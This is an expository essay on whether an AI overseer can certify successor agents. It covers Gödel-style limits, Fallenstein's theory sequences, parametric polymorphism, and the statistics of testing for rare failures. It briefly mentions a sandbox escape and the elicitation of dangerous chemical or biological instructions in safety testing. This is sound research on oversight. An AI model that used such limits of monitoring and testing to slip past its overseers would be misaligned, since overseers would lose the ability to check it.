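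With several placeholders, some nested inside others, correcting one guess can spoil another, so the method works only if the corrections always end. In 1927 Hilbert thought that, for ordinary analysis, little remained to be done beyond proving that they do. A few years later Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ruled out a finitary proof even for Peano arithmetic if, as is now generally accepted, Peano arithmetic includes all the methods Hilbert's school counted as finitary. Gerhard Gentzen did prove Peano arithmetic consistent in 1936, but he used a form of induction over an infinite ordering that Peano arithmetic cannot justify. Zach concludes that Hilbert's method removes the infinite from the proofs under study, but the argument that the method always works can reintroduce it.

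Hilbert's reasoning about Fermat still holds after Gödel's theorem, but the theorem ruled out the plan to use a weak, uncontroversial theory to certify a strong one. This is also a setback for AI oversight, because a human overseer would like to certify a successor using simpler reasoning than the successor's own. If the successor's theory includes all of the overseer's methods of proof, the overseer can't prove that theory consistent.

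The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to Hilbert's programme by Craig Smorynski, who held that ideal mathematics should prove only the real statements that finitary mathematics can prove. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that it proves others too. Michael Detlefsen replied that ideal mathematics only has to avoid conflict with real mathematics. An overseer needs no more than Detlefsen's condition, because people would build a successor to prove true refutable claims that the overseer cannot.

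### Fallenstein's endless sequence of sound theories

If the overseer's theory is stronger than the successor's, Gödel's theorem no longer stands in the way. The difficulty is to continue for ever without running out of strength. The endless sequence that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found had each theory prove the next one sound, and its theories proved falsehoods. Fallenstein made each theory prove only that the next is consistent. The theories are

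Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)),

where PA is Peano arithmetic, Con(Tₙ₊₁) states that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and ψ(n) is much the same condition as in the earlier sequence, namely that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. T₅, for example, is Peano arithmetic with the additional axiom that T₆ is consistent unless 5 encodes such a proof.

As before, Peano arithmetic can check the condition for any particular n if ZFC is consistent, so Tₙ proves outright that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. We still need the condition ψ(n), because without it every theory in the sequence would be inconsistent. To see why, let X be the statement "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent". In PA + X, which is Peano arithmetic with X added as an axiom, we can reason as follows.

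1. Take a theory in the sequence that is consistent. By X there is one.
2. This theory proves that the next one is consistent, so it proves X.
3. It also contains Peano arithmetic, so it proves everything that PA + X proves.
4. Since it is consistent, PA + X is consistent too.

PA + X has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that X is false, so no theory in the sequence is consistent. The condition ψ(n) blocks step 2, because for an unspecified theory in the sequence that step needs the single statement that ψ(n) holds for every n, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

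Fallenstein's proof that the theories are consistent begins by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Some number would then encode a contradiction in ZFC. If the smallest such number is 3, the condition in T₃ fails, so its extra axiom has no effect and T₃ proves exactly what Peano arithmetic proves. T₂ is then Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. T₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that T₂ is consistent, and T₀ is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that T₁ is consistent. ZFC can prove all of these theories consistent, and the same reasoning works for any other number. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

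If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this by verifying the contradiction, and could then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the other theories follows one by one. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove this in the same way. But T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, so T₀ would be inconsistent.

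The only axiom that Tₙ adds to Peano arithmetic is that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds. This axiom is true because Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ is sound, meaning that it proves nothing false.

### How the trust passes down

An agent that reasons in T₀ can prove that T₁ is consistent, and therefore that every refutable theorem of T₁ is true. To approve a successor that reasons in T₁, the agent needs to know that if T₁ proves "action b implies the goal G", then b does imply G. It can know this if G is a refutable claim and a mechanical check can tell whether the successor has taken action b, because "b implies G" is then also refutable. The successor can approve an agent that reasons in T₂ in the same way, and so on without end.

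The requirement on actions rules out some natural descriptions of actions. Suppose the action is "never touch the switch" and the goal is that the tank never overflows. A counterexample to "the action implies the goal" would be an overflow in a world where nobody ever touches the switch, but no finite observation can show that nobody ever will.

The theories still become weaker along the sequence. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. In a finite tower of theories, losses like this eventually leave the agent unable to approve any successor, but in Fallenstein's sequence they stay small. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*, and since ordinals cannot decrease forever, all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal. An agent that starts there can hand over to an unlimited number of successors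 of similar mathematical strength. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as Peano arithmetic, but had not had time to check.

T₁ proves less than T₀, but an agent using T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁. Being weaker than another theory is not enough reason to reject T₁, since T₀ is itself weaker than the theory formed by adding the statement that T₀ is consistent. The successor may still be far more capable than its predecessor. A theory's strength concerns what one could prove in it with unlimited time, whereas a better successor may find proofs much faster or think of better plans.

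### "Do not destroy the world"

Fallenstein's example goal can be written as "for every time t, nothing destroys the world before t". This is a refutable claim if a mechanical check can determine what happens before any given t. Fallenstein obtains such a check by assuming that the world is computable, meaning that a program could in principle simulate it, and that only a bounded amount of computation can happen before time t. Without these assumptions, the claim would still begin with "for every time", but finding out whether the world still exists at a particular time might require an endless calculation.

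The assumption also matters because a theory can contradict a false claim about a program by recomputing the run in which the program misbehaves, but it can't recompute a physical event such as a flood. If a successor's axioms described the package registry in the Hugging Face incident as wrongly as the tests did, the successor could prove that nothing can leave the isolated environment without reaching a contradiction. A contradiction would appear only if someone added a record of the escape as a new axiom after it had happened.

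Fallenstein avoids the problem by treating the world as a program that the theory can describe exactly. This is reasonable for claims about source code, but for claims about anything else, consistency guarantees only that the successor is right about its model of the world.

### Comparing plans by discounted utility

Many goals are not prohibitions. An agent meant to improve things has to compare plans, and a plan's value may depend on everything that happens afterwards. Fallenstein and Soares found a way to turn one such comparison into a refutable claim.

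In their setup, a plan has an expected utility between 0 and 1 at each future step. The steps have weights that add up to a finite total, so later steps eventually count for very little. A plan's value is the weighted sum of its utilities. As before, the agent follows a suggested plan only after proving that its value is at least that of the default, or fallback. Both values are infinite sums, so the claim does not look refutable at first. But it is equivalent to the following claim. For every T and every T′,

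(weighted utility of the plan up to step T) + (all the weight after step T) ≥ (weighted utility of the fallback up to step T′).

The left side is the most the plan can be worth, given its first T steps, because it assumes a perfect score from then on. The right side is the least the fallback can be worth, because it assumes a score of zero after step T′. If the plan is at least as good as the fallback, the left side is never smaller than the right. If the plan is worse by any amount, then for large enough T and T′ both sides are so close to the true values that the left side is smaller, which gives a finite counterexample to the false claim.

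The utilities, the weights and the total of all the weights must be computable fractions. Calculating how much weight is left after step T requires the total. Fractions are necessary because a computer can always determine which of two fractions is larger. It can't always do this for numbers it can only approximate to more and more decimal places, because they might agree at every place it checks.

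In this example, the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. A plan is worth 0 at each of its first two steps, and the fallback is worth 1 at its first step. The table shows what an agent can conclude as it calculates more steps of each.

| Steps calculated | Most the plan can be worth | Least the fallback can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

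After one step, the plan could still match the fallback by scoring 1 at every later step. After two steps, it can reach at most 1/4, less than the 1/2 the fallback has already scored. This refutes the claim that the plan is at least as good as the fallback, whatever happens from the third step on. The agent finds this counterexample by calculating from its model, without anyone having to carry out the plan.

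The same calculation limits the endless postponement in the procrastination paradox. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 at the step when it happens. The plan in the table then corresponds to waiting at least two steps, and the fallback to pressing at once. Waiting is worse than pressing at once, so an agent that reasons in a sound theory cannot prove that waiting is at least as good.

The drawback is that the agent places limited value on the future. If all steps counted equally, an agent could never reject a plan for a bad start, because enough good steps later could always make up for it. With the weights in the table, all the steps after the tenth together count for less than a thousandth of the total. A designer can choose weights that shrink more slowly, but as long as the weights have a finite total, all the steps beyond some point together count for almost nothing.

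Fallenstein and Soares state that an agent using Tₙ can trust a later version of itself that uses Tₙ₊₁ if this comparison replaces the original one. They omit the details for lack of space and call the result a partial solution.

### Why "strictly better" is different

Requiring a plan to be strictly better than the fallback turns the refutable claim into an existence claim. If the plan really is better, calculating enough steps will establish it, because at some point the least the plan can be worth exceeds the most the fallback can be worth. If it is not better, there may be no finite refutation. Suppose the plan and the fallback both earn nothing at every step. After ten steps the plan could still earn up to 1/1024, and after twenty steps about a millionth, so no finite number of steps rules out that the plan is slightly better.

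A consistent theory can prove a false claim if no finite counterexample could refute that claim. Suppose a plan earns 1 at any step whose number encodes a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and 0 at every other step, while a fallback always earns 0. A successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent can prove that the plan is strictly better than the fallback, which is false. It can also prove that the plan is at least as good, which is true.

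This affects designs such as the Gödel machine, which needs a proof that a rewrite is strictly better. A designer could recover the refutable form by requiring a fixed margin, such as "better by at least 1/100", since this only adds a constant to the fallback's side of the comparison. The Gödel machine still would not work, because it could not rule out that its unchanged copy would happen to approve the best possible plan, which no rewrite can beat.

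### No theory of this kind proves its own Π₁-soundness

Since consistency and Π₁-soundness are equivalent, Gödel's second theorem can be restated in terms of Π₁-soundness. *A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) gives this version at the start. If a theory is strong enough, a computer can list its theorems, and every refutable claim it proves is true, then the theory does not prove that every refutable claim it proves is true.

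So an agent cannot fully trust its own theory, even on refutable claims. An agent that reasons in T₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, but it cannot use the same argument to approve an exact copy of itself. Suppose it only needs to correct a spelling mistake in a code comment. The corrected version would still reason in T₀, so the agent would have to move it to T₁ before approving the change. This is easy, since there is always another theory in the sequence, but every rewrite has to change the agent's axioms.

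The ways around the theorem are of little use to an overseer. Towsner and Walsh study theories whose language also covers sets of numbers, and show that some of these prove their own soundness for a richer class of claims when they are described indirectly. Take a theory U that is sound for this class. Let T have the axioms of U if U is sound for the class, and no axioms otherwise. In both cases T is sound for the class, and T can prove this. T is the same theory as U, but T cannot prove that it is, because it would then prove the soundness of U under its ordinary description. If a successor proved its own soundness this way, the proof would leave open which axioms the successor has.

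Some very weak theories of arithmetic do prove their own consistency in the ordinary sense. They avoid Gödel's theorem by not proving that every pair of numbers has a product. A successor restricted to one of these theories would be unable to prove that fact, which ordinary reasoning about programs uses constantly.

### Where the belief in consistency comes from

Fallenstein's sequence looks contrived because an agent that moves cargo has no obvious reason to care whether the number 5 encodes a contradiction in set theory. An agent can prove that T₁ is consistent, that T₁ proves T₂ consistent, and so on for any theory it names. The condition about set theory is there only to stop Peano arithmetic from proving that this continues for the whole sequence.

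Fallenstein gives a variant that avoids ZFC, in which ψ(n) states that n does not encode a contradiction in T₀ itself. These theories are all consistent if Peano arithmetic is consistent and stays consistent however many times we add the statement that the theory so far is consistent. Most mathematicians would find this easier to accept than the consistency of ZFC. However, the variant keeps the artificial condition and still requires us to assume that something is consistent.

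Kang and Kim similarly argue that a proof provides assurance only relative to a consistent theory that somebody fixed before choosing the statement to prove. Otherwise, one could add the statement as an axiom. Suppose a successor cannot prove "this program never sends out the customer file" and adopts it as an axiom instead. If the statement is false, the successor's theory becomes inconsistent, because the theory can reproduce the run in which the program sends the file. But finding the contradiction may be as hard as finding that run. Checking whether a successor's theory is consistent can therefore be as hard as checking whether its claims are true.

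The restriction to refutable claims helps most when the overseer has a separate reason to believe the theory is consistent. In Fallenstein's sequence, the predecessor has a proof of consistency. A human overseer could require the successor to use a standard theory such as ZFC. Believing that ZFC is consistent would then justify accepting every refutable claim the successor proves in it, including claims about programs nobody has written yet. But "ZFC is consistent" is itself a refutable claim. No weaker theory can prove it, and the main evidence for it is that mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction.

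## Passing on trust in stronger claims

In Fallenstein's endless sequence, each agent can accept the next one's refutable claims. Agents in an endless sequence can also pass on trust in stronger claims, such as the Π₂ claim that a system eventually obeys every stop order. Logicians have shown that this works for all Π₂ claims and first fails at the next level, Π₃.

### n-consistency

A theory is *n-consistent* if it contradicts no true Πₙ claim. A 1-consistent theory, for example, is compatible with every true refutable claim. Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent but not 1-consistent, because it contradicts the true refutable claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For theories with enough arithmetic, 0-consistency is ordinary consistency.

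*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) relies on the fact that a theory with enough arithmetic is n-consistent exactly when all its Σₙ theorems are true, and also exactly when all its Πₙ₊₁ theorems are true.

1. Suppose that T is 1-consistent and proves the existence claim "for some w, R(w)". If this were false, "every w fails R" would be a true refutable claim that contradicts T. So the existence claim is true.
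2. Suppose that T proves the Π₂ claim "for every v, for some w, R(v, w)", and that this fails when v is 12. Then T also proves "for some w, R(12, w)", which is a false existence claim. Step 1 rules this out, so the Π₂ claim is true.
3. Conversely, suppose that all of T's Π₂ theorems are true. If T contradicted a true refutable claim, it would prove a false existence claim. Existence claims count as Π₂ claims with an idle "for every", so this cannot happen.

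For n = 0, this is the familiar equivalence between consistency and Π₁-soundness. The table shows the three lowest levels. Its last column concerns infinite sequences of theories in which each theory has the property and proves that the next one does.

| Property | Classes whose theorems are all true | Example of a claim | Can a computer list an endless sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| consistent | Π₁ | The system never sends the file out. | yes |
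| 1-consistent | Σ₁ and Π₂ | The system eventually obeys every stop order. | yes |
| 2-consistent | Σ₂ and Π₃ | After every update there comes a date from which the system never again deletes a log entry. | no |

### When each theory proves the next consistent

The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer could list an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that it could, even if all the theories are sound and contain Peano arithmetic. Smoryński's 1985 book on self-reference records the answer, so Fallenstein's 2013 sequence was a new example of something logicians already knew to exist.

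The three also proved that Peano arithmetic cannot show, in a single theorem, that every theory in such a sequence proves the next one consistent. It can only show this for one theory at a time. Fallenstein's condition about set theory prevents the general proof, and any other such sequence needs some device with the same effect. An overseer who assumes that ZFC is consistent can prove the general result for Fallenstein's sequence, but this overseer's theory is stronger than that of any agent in the sequence.

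Every theory in such a sequence has an axiom about the next, so the definition seems to have no starting point. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, a note from the same 2013 workshop as Fallenstein's, shows that this causes no problem. If Peano arithmetic proves that two sequences both satisfy the definition, they have the same theorems.

This gives a shorter proof that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories and Fallenstein's would all be inconsistent without the conditions in their axioms. Without its condition, either definition is satisfied by a sequence of inconsistent theories, and since each definition has only one solution, the theories it defines must be inconsistent.

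An endless sequence of theories can even pass on trust in every kind of claim, if the theories are allowed to prove falsehoods. Visser's *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles* (1988) studied a sequence in which each theory proves, for every claim, that the claim is true if the next theory proves it. In Łełyk and Walsh's presentation, the axioms of the nth theory depend on whether any number up to n encodes a contradiction in standard set theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used nearly the same device 25 years later.

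Visser's theories are consistent but not 1-consistent. Agents that reasoned in them would accept everything their successors proved, but only the claims that a finite counterexample could refute would be guaranteed true. Visser writes that such hierarchies "rest on presumption", because each theory presupposes that the next is right, and there is no last theory to support the others.

### When each theory proves the next 1-consistent

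Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, constructed a sequence for 1-consistency. They start from a weak theory of arithmetic and consider repeatedly adding the statement that the theory so far is 1-consistent. The nth theory in their sequence is the weak theory plus one sentence, which states that

- some number p encodes a proof of a false existence claim in a certain fragment of Peano arithmetic, and
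- the theory that results from p − n repetitions is 1-consistent.

The first part is false, because everything the fragment proves is true. The theory can prove of any particular number that it does not encode such a proof, but this shows only that p is larger than that number. The number of repetitions therefore falls by one from each theory to the next, but every theory in the sequence proves that at least one repetition is left. Pakhomov and Walsh show that the false sentence has no false Π₂ consequences, so all the theories are 1-consistent.

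A designer would presumably prefer theories that prove no falsehoods at all. We can get them by applying a more general construction of Łełyk and Walsh to Peano arithmetic. The nth theory is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that the next theory is 1-consistent if no number up to n encodes a proof of a false existence claim in a certain stronger theory. This applies Fallenstein's method one level higher. The added axioms are true, so the theories are sound.

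The construction requires the stronger theory to be 1-consistent. That theory combines a fragment of Peano arithmetic with the statement that one can add 1-consistency to Peano arithmetic any finite number of times. Anyone who believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true has good reason to accept that the stronger theory is 1-consistent.

An agent in such a sequence can have a Π₂ goal and approve its successor in the same way that Fallenstein's agents do when their goal is refutable. The same requirement on actions applies.

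If every agent has a deadline for finding a proof, the agent can also accept existence claims, such as the claim in the procrastination paradox that a later agent will press the button. A 1-consistent theory proves this claim only if it is true, so if an agent waits because it found a proof, a later agent will press the button. That later agent must reach its deadline without finding a proof of its own.

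### Why the sequence fails for 2-consistency

Pakhomov and Walsh also proved that a computer cannot list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent. Let D be the statement that a computer can list an endless sequence of theories in which the first is 2-consistent and each proves that the next is 2-consistent. They add D to a weak theory of arithmetic and reason as follows.

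1. Take such a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and remove T₀.
2. Each remaining theory still proves that the next is 2-consistent. This is a true Π₂ claim, because it says that for every theory in the list there is a proof.
3. T₀ is 2-consistent, so adding this true Π₂ claim to T₀ produces no contradiction.
4. T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. Together with the added claim, this says that T₁, T₂ and so on form a sequence of the kind that D describes. So T₀ with the added claim proves D.
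5. D is therefore compatible with T₀, and also with the weak arithmetic that T₀ contains.

The weak arithmetic with D added has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent, so D is false.

The failure comes at 2-consistency because of step 3. "Every link holds" is a Π₂ claim, and a theory that is only 1-consistent may contradict true Π₂ claims. The first theory in a 1-consistent sequence can therefore prove that some link fails even when every link holds. But if Peano arithmetic proves that every link holds, so does T₀, and a similar argument then works with ordinary consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh use this to give a new proof of the limit found by Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay.

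The procrastination paradox gives another way to see the result. Without deadlines, an agent presses the button only if its theory has no proof that a later agent will press. So "some later agent presses" means that, for some later agent, no proof exists that an agent after it will press, which is a Σ₂ claim. The argument that led every agent to wait requires only that each theory trust the next on claims of this form. If each theory proves that the next one's Σ₂ theorems are true, the first theory proves the false claim that somebody will press, so it is not 2-consistent.

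### Sequences that no computer can list

The logicians Montalbán and Shavrukov asked whether a sequence for 2-consistency becomes possible with a more powerful machine, such as one that can look up whether any given program ever stops. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the theories refer to their successors.

A formula can describe the next theory by specifying which sentences are its axioms. A sequence for 2-consistency then exists, and the formula can be as simple as Π₁. Alternatively, the formula can pick out a program that lists the next theory's axioms. If each theory must prove that the formula picks out some program, no Σ₂ formula works, but a Π₂ formula does. The more powerful machine's sequences all have Σ₂ descriptions, so under this requirement it cannot produce a suitable sequence of programs.

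The positive answers are of limited use to a designer, because an agent about to run a successor's code needs to know that this particular code is trustworthy. In one version of the construction, each theory is a base theory plus a single sentence that a computer could print. But each theory proves only that *whatever theory fits the description* is 2-consistent, and cannot prove that the printed axioms fit it. Towsner and Walsh's theories that prove their own soundness under an indirect description have much the same defect.

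*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) covers a much richer class of claims, called Π¹₁, which begin with "for every set of numbers" and can state, for example, that a certain ordering contains no endless descending sequence. It reports that if theories contain a standard theory of sets of numbers and all their Π¹₁ theorems are true, they cannot form an endless sequence, even one that no machine could list, in which each theory proves that all the Π¹₁ theorems of the next are true.

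### What a designer would have to assume

These theorems are about theories, not agent designs, but they show that an endless sequence is no reason to limit trust to refutable claims. A designer whose agents act only on proofs could let them trust Π₂ claims as well.

To accept the Π₂ claims of an agent that reasons in T₀, an overseer has to start by assuming that T₀ is 1-consistent, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. A single contradiction would refute the belief that T₀ is consistent, but 1-consistency is itself a Π₂ claim, since it says that every existence claim T₀ proves has an example. Suppose ZFC proves that a certain program stops, and the program is still running after a year. For as long as it keeps running, the overseer can't tell whether ZFC is wrong or the program needs more time.

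That nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in a century is therefore much stronger evidence for its consistency than for its 1-consistency. Someone who believes the axioms are true accepts both. An overseer who relies only on the track record has a reason to trust successors only on refutable claims, but that reason concerns what finite evidence can show, not how far an endless sequence can go.

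At either level, the designer also needs artificial axioms. Walsh calls it a well-known empirical fact that the theories mathematicians actually use, from weak arithmetic to strong set theories, line up in order of strength with no endless descent. All the known endless descents come from self-reference or similar tricks. Nobody has proved that natural theories must line up this way, partly because "natural" has no precise definition.

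### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also includes Fallenstein's idea of *parametric polymorphism*, which lets every agent use the same theory. The name comes from a programming term for code that works the same way on any type of data. Each agent proves that its successor is safe for κ further steps, where κ is an unspecified number.

One way to set this up is to add the symbol κ to the language of Peano arithmetic. The theory P consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every statement φ(κ), the axiom

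if κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

P can therefore trust its own theorems, but each use of this trust lowers the number by one.

Suppose the goal is that no harm ever occurs. An agent takes an action only if P proves that the action leads to no harm for κ steps, including the current one. If the agent finds no such action, it shuts down, which we assume P can prove harmless. The agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule by reasoning as follows.

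1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove, since no harm can occur in zero steps.
2. If κ > 0, the agent first checks that building the successor does no harm in the present step.
3. The successor will shut down or take an action that P proves harmless for κ steps.
4. By the axiom, that action is harmless for at least κ − 1 steps.
5. The present step and the κ − 1 steps after it make κ steps. So building the successor is harmless for κ steps.

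This is what the agent's rule requires, so the agent may build the successor. The successor can use the same proof to approve the next agent, and no agent has to move to a weaker theory.

Someone outside the system can show by induction that P's theorems are true whichever whole number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the added axioms hold trivially because each applies only when κ > 0, so all of P's theorems are true. Suppose they are all true when κ is some number n. If P proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is what the axiom requires when κ is n + 1. So the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are also true for n + 1. The first agent's action is thus harmless for any number of steps, so no harm ever occurs.

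The agent cannot carry out this induction in P, because the result would imply that P is consistent. It cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0. Since the added axioms have no effect when κ is 0, every theorem of P that does not mention κ is already a theorem of Peano arithmetic. The agent can prove that its successors are safe for κ steps, but it can prove they are safe for ten steps only if this is provable in Peano arithmetic. A human who accepts the induction therefore knows more about the long-term safety of these agents than the agents can prove.

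In parametric polymorphism, the goal φ can have any logical form, so the method is not restricted to refutable claims. For example, the goal could be that the system eventually obeys every stop order issued in the next κ steps, provided each agent can ensure that an order issued in its own step is obeyed. The method does not work for the goal that somebody eventually presses a button, because when κ is 0 the agent has no grounds for trusting its successor, and the claim that somebody will press the button is not automatically true, unlike "no harm for zero steps".

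## What a record of passed tests supports

A predecessor that reasons by proof may be able to show that its successor's theory is consistent. Most overseers have no such proof, so they run the successor and look for violations. One failed test refutes a claim such as "no run ever sends the file out", but no number of passed tests proves it. A long clean record supports the claim that the successor rarely fails, but only if the tests resemble its real work.

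### No rule for giving up the search is reliable

A tester needs a rule for when to stop looking for counterexamples. Kang and Kim proved that any rule that computes the number of attempts beforehand passes infinitely many unsafe programs, however well the tester chooses the inputs. They call this result *Proposer Independence*.

Only the answer "no violation found" can be wrong, because anyone can confirm the answer "unsafe" by repeating the run that produced the violation.

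The result depends on the condition that no procedure can sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe. Kang and Kim derive this condition from Alan Turing's theorem that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Given an unsafe program Q and any program M, one can build a new program that simulates M and then, if M stops, runs Q. As long as the simulation does no harm itself and doesn't interfere with Q, the new program is unsafe exactly when M stops. A procedure that correctly sorted all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore also determine which programs stop.

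In this construction, the combined program does nothing wrong while M is running, then does whatever Q does. If M runs longer than the tester allows, the tester misses Q's behavior.

The theorem does not apply if the tester knows in advance how far to search. For example, a function that takes a 16-bit input and always stops within a thousand steps has only 65,536 cases to test, and passing all of them proves that the function is safe.

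### Real machines have finitely many states

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, which have a finite number of states, though usually too many to examine. Kang and Kim accept this but answer that examining every reachable state would be a proof rather than a test, because the overseer would know that the list of states was complete.

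Some systems are small enough to check completely. A lift controller with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, and a laptop can go through them all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives chess as an example of a finite problem that is still out of reach, because its simple rules allow around 10⁴⁴ positions. The paper argues that a fixed finite system can always be checked in principle, but that in the worst case this is one of the problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. A designer can try to avoid the hardest cases by keeping the part that enforces a rule small, or by building the system so that a proof can cover all its states without listing them.

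### How many clean tests a low failure rate needs

Suppose that each use of the successor fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5 per cent when

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

After n tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and medical researchers use it to bound the risk of side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

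| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |
| 300 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 |

Three million clean tests are compatible with a thousand failures in a billion uses. Even at a failure rate of one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses is 63 per cent. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, an overseer needs about 300 billion clean tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) says that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions of queries a day.

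The 95 per cent describes the testing method. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean record could still turn up, but less than one time in twenty. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system that fails once in 200 uses gets through a thousand tests without a failure about 0.7 per cent of the time. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 200 takes 598 clean tests, and a system that fails once in 100 uses would pass all of them about once in 400 attempts.

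No finite sample can refute the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. Even ten failures in ten tests are possible at that rate, though extremely unlikely. A single failure rules out only a rate of exactly zero. If the overseer knew the exact probability of every input, a list of failing inputs whose probabilities add up to more than one in a million would refute the claim, but a sample of real use doesn't include those probabilities.

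Taken literally, the rule of trusting only refutable claims would let an overseer accept "the successor never fails" but not "the successor fails less than once in a million uses". This makes little sense, because the first claim implies the second and tests can support only the second. For claims about frequency, a more sensible rule would allow any claim that, if false, evidence could show to be extremely improbable.

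Kang and Kim would not count such evidence as assurance. In their terms, a claim is assured when someone has a derivation of it, and assurance has no degrees. They call a system with a clean record and no proof a "lucky guesser". They also object to treating the independence of data as an axiom, and the rule of three depends on that independence. Independence is the weak point of this evidence, but their conclusion is too strict for most decisions. An overseer choosing between a successor with a million clean runs and one with ten has a reason to prefer the first.

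### What aircraft engineers found

Engineers dealt with these numbers long before language models existed. A common requirement in civil aviation was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

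Testing cannot confirm very low failure rates. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered testing a program, repairing each fault as it appears, and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

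Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s).

After a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another thousand without failing, and about one chance in a thousand of running another million. To be more confident, an observer needs other knowledge, such as how people built the program. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which a thousand hours of testing support a median time to failure of a million hours only if the observer more or less believed that figure beforehand.

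Computers have since become much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and say that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The doubts then shift to the test equipment and to the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each result was correct. The doubt about the oracle is serious when a successor is more capable than its overseer. If the overseer can't tell when advice is harmful, three billion clean tests show only that the oracle detected no failures.

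### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Getting more information from each test can improve on the rule of three. An ordinary test of a language model records whether an answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead measure a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces the harmful behaviour in response. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still produce the harmful behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand.

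The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow with the size of the set, and Jones and colleagues found that it grows predictably. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores in a small set, and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a larger set.

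They tried this on requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries for each. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here because they make a model look safer than it is.

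These are good results for behaviour that the smaller set may never have produced. But the forecasts extend to about a thousand times the tested number of queries, while going from a thousand queries to a billion uses means extending to a million times that number. The line is also based on only ten points, so it can change depending on which queries are in the set.

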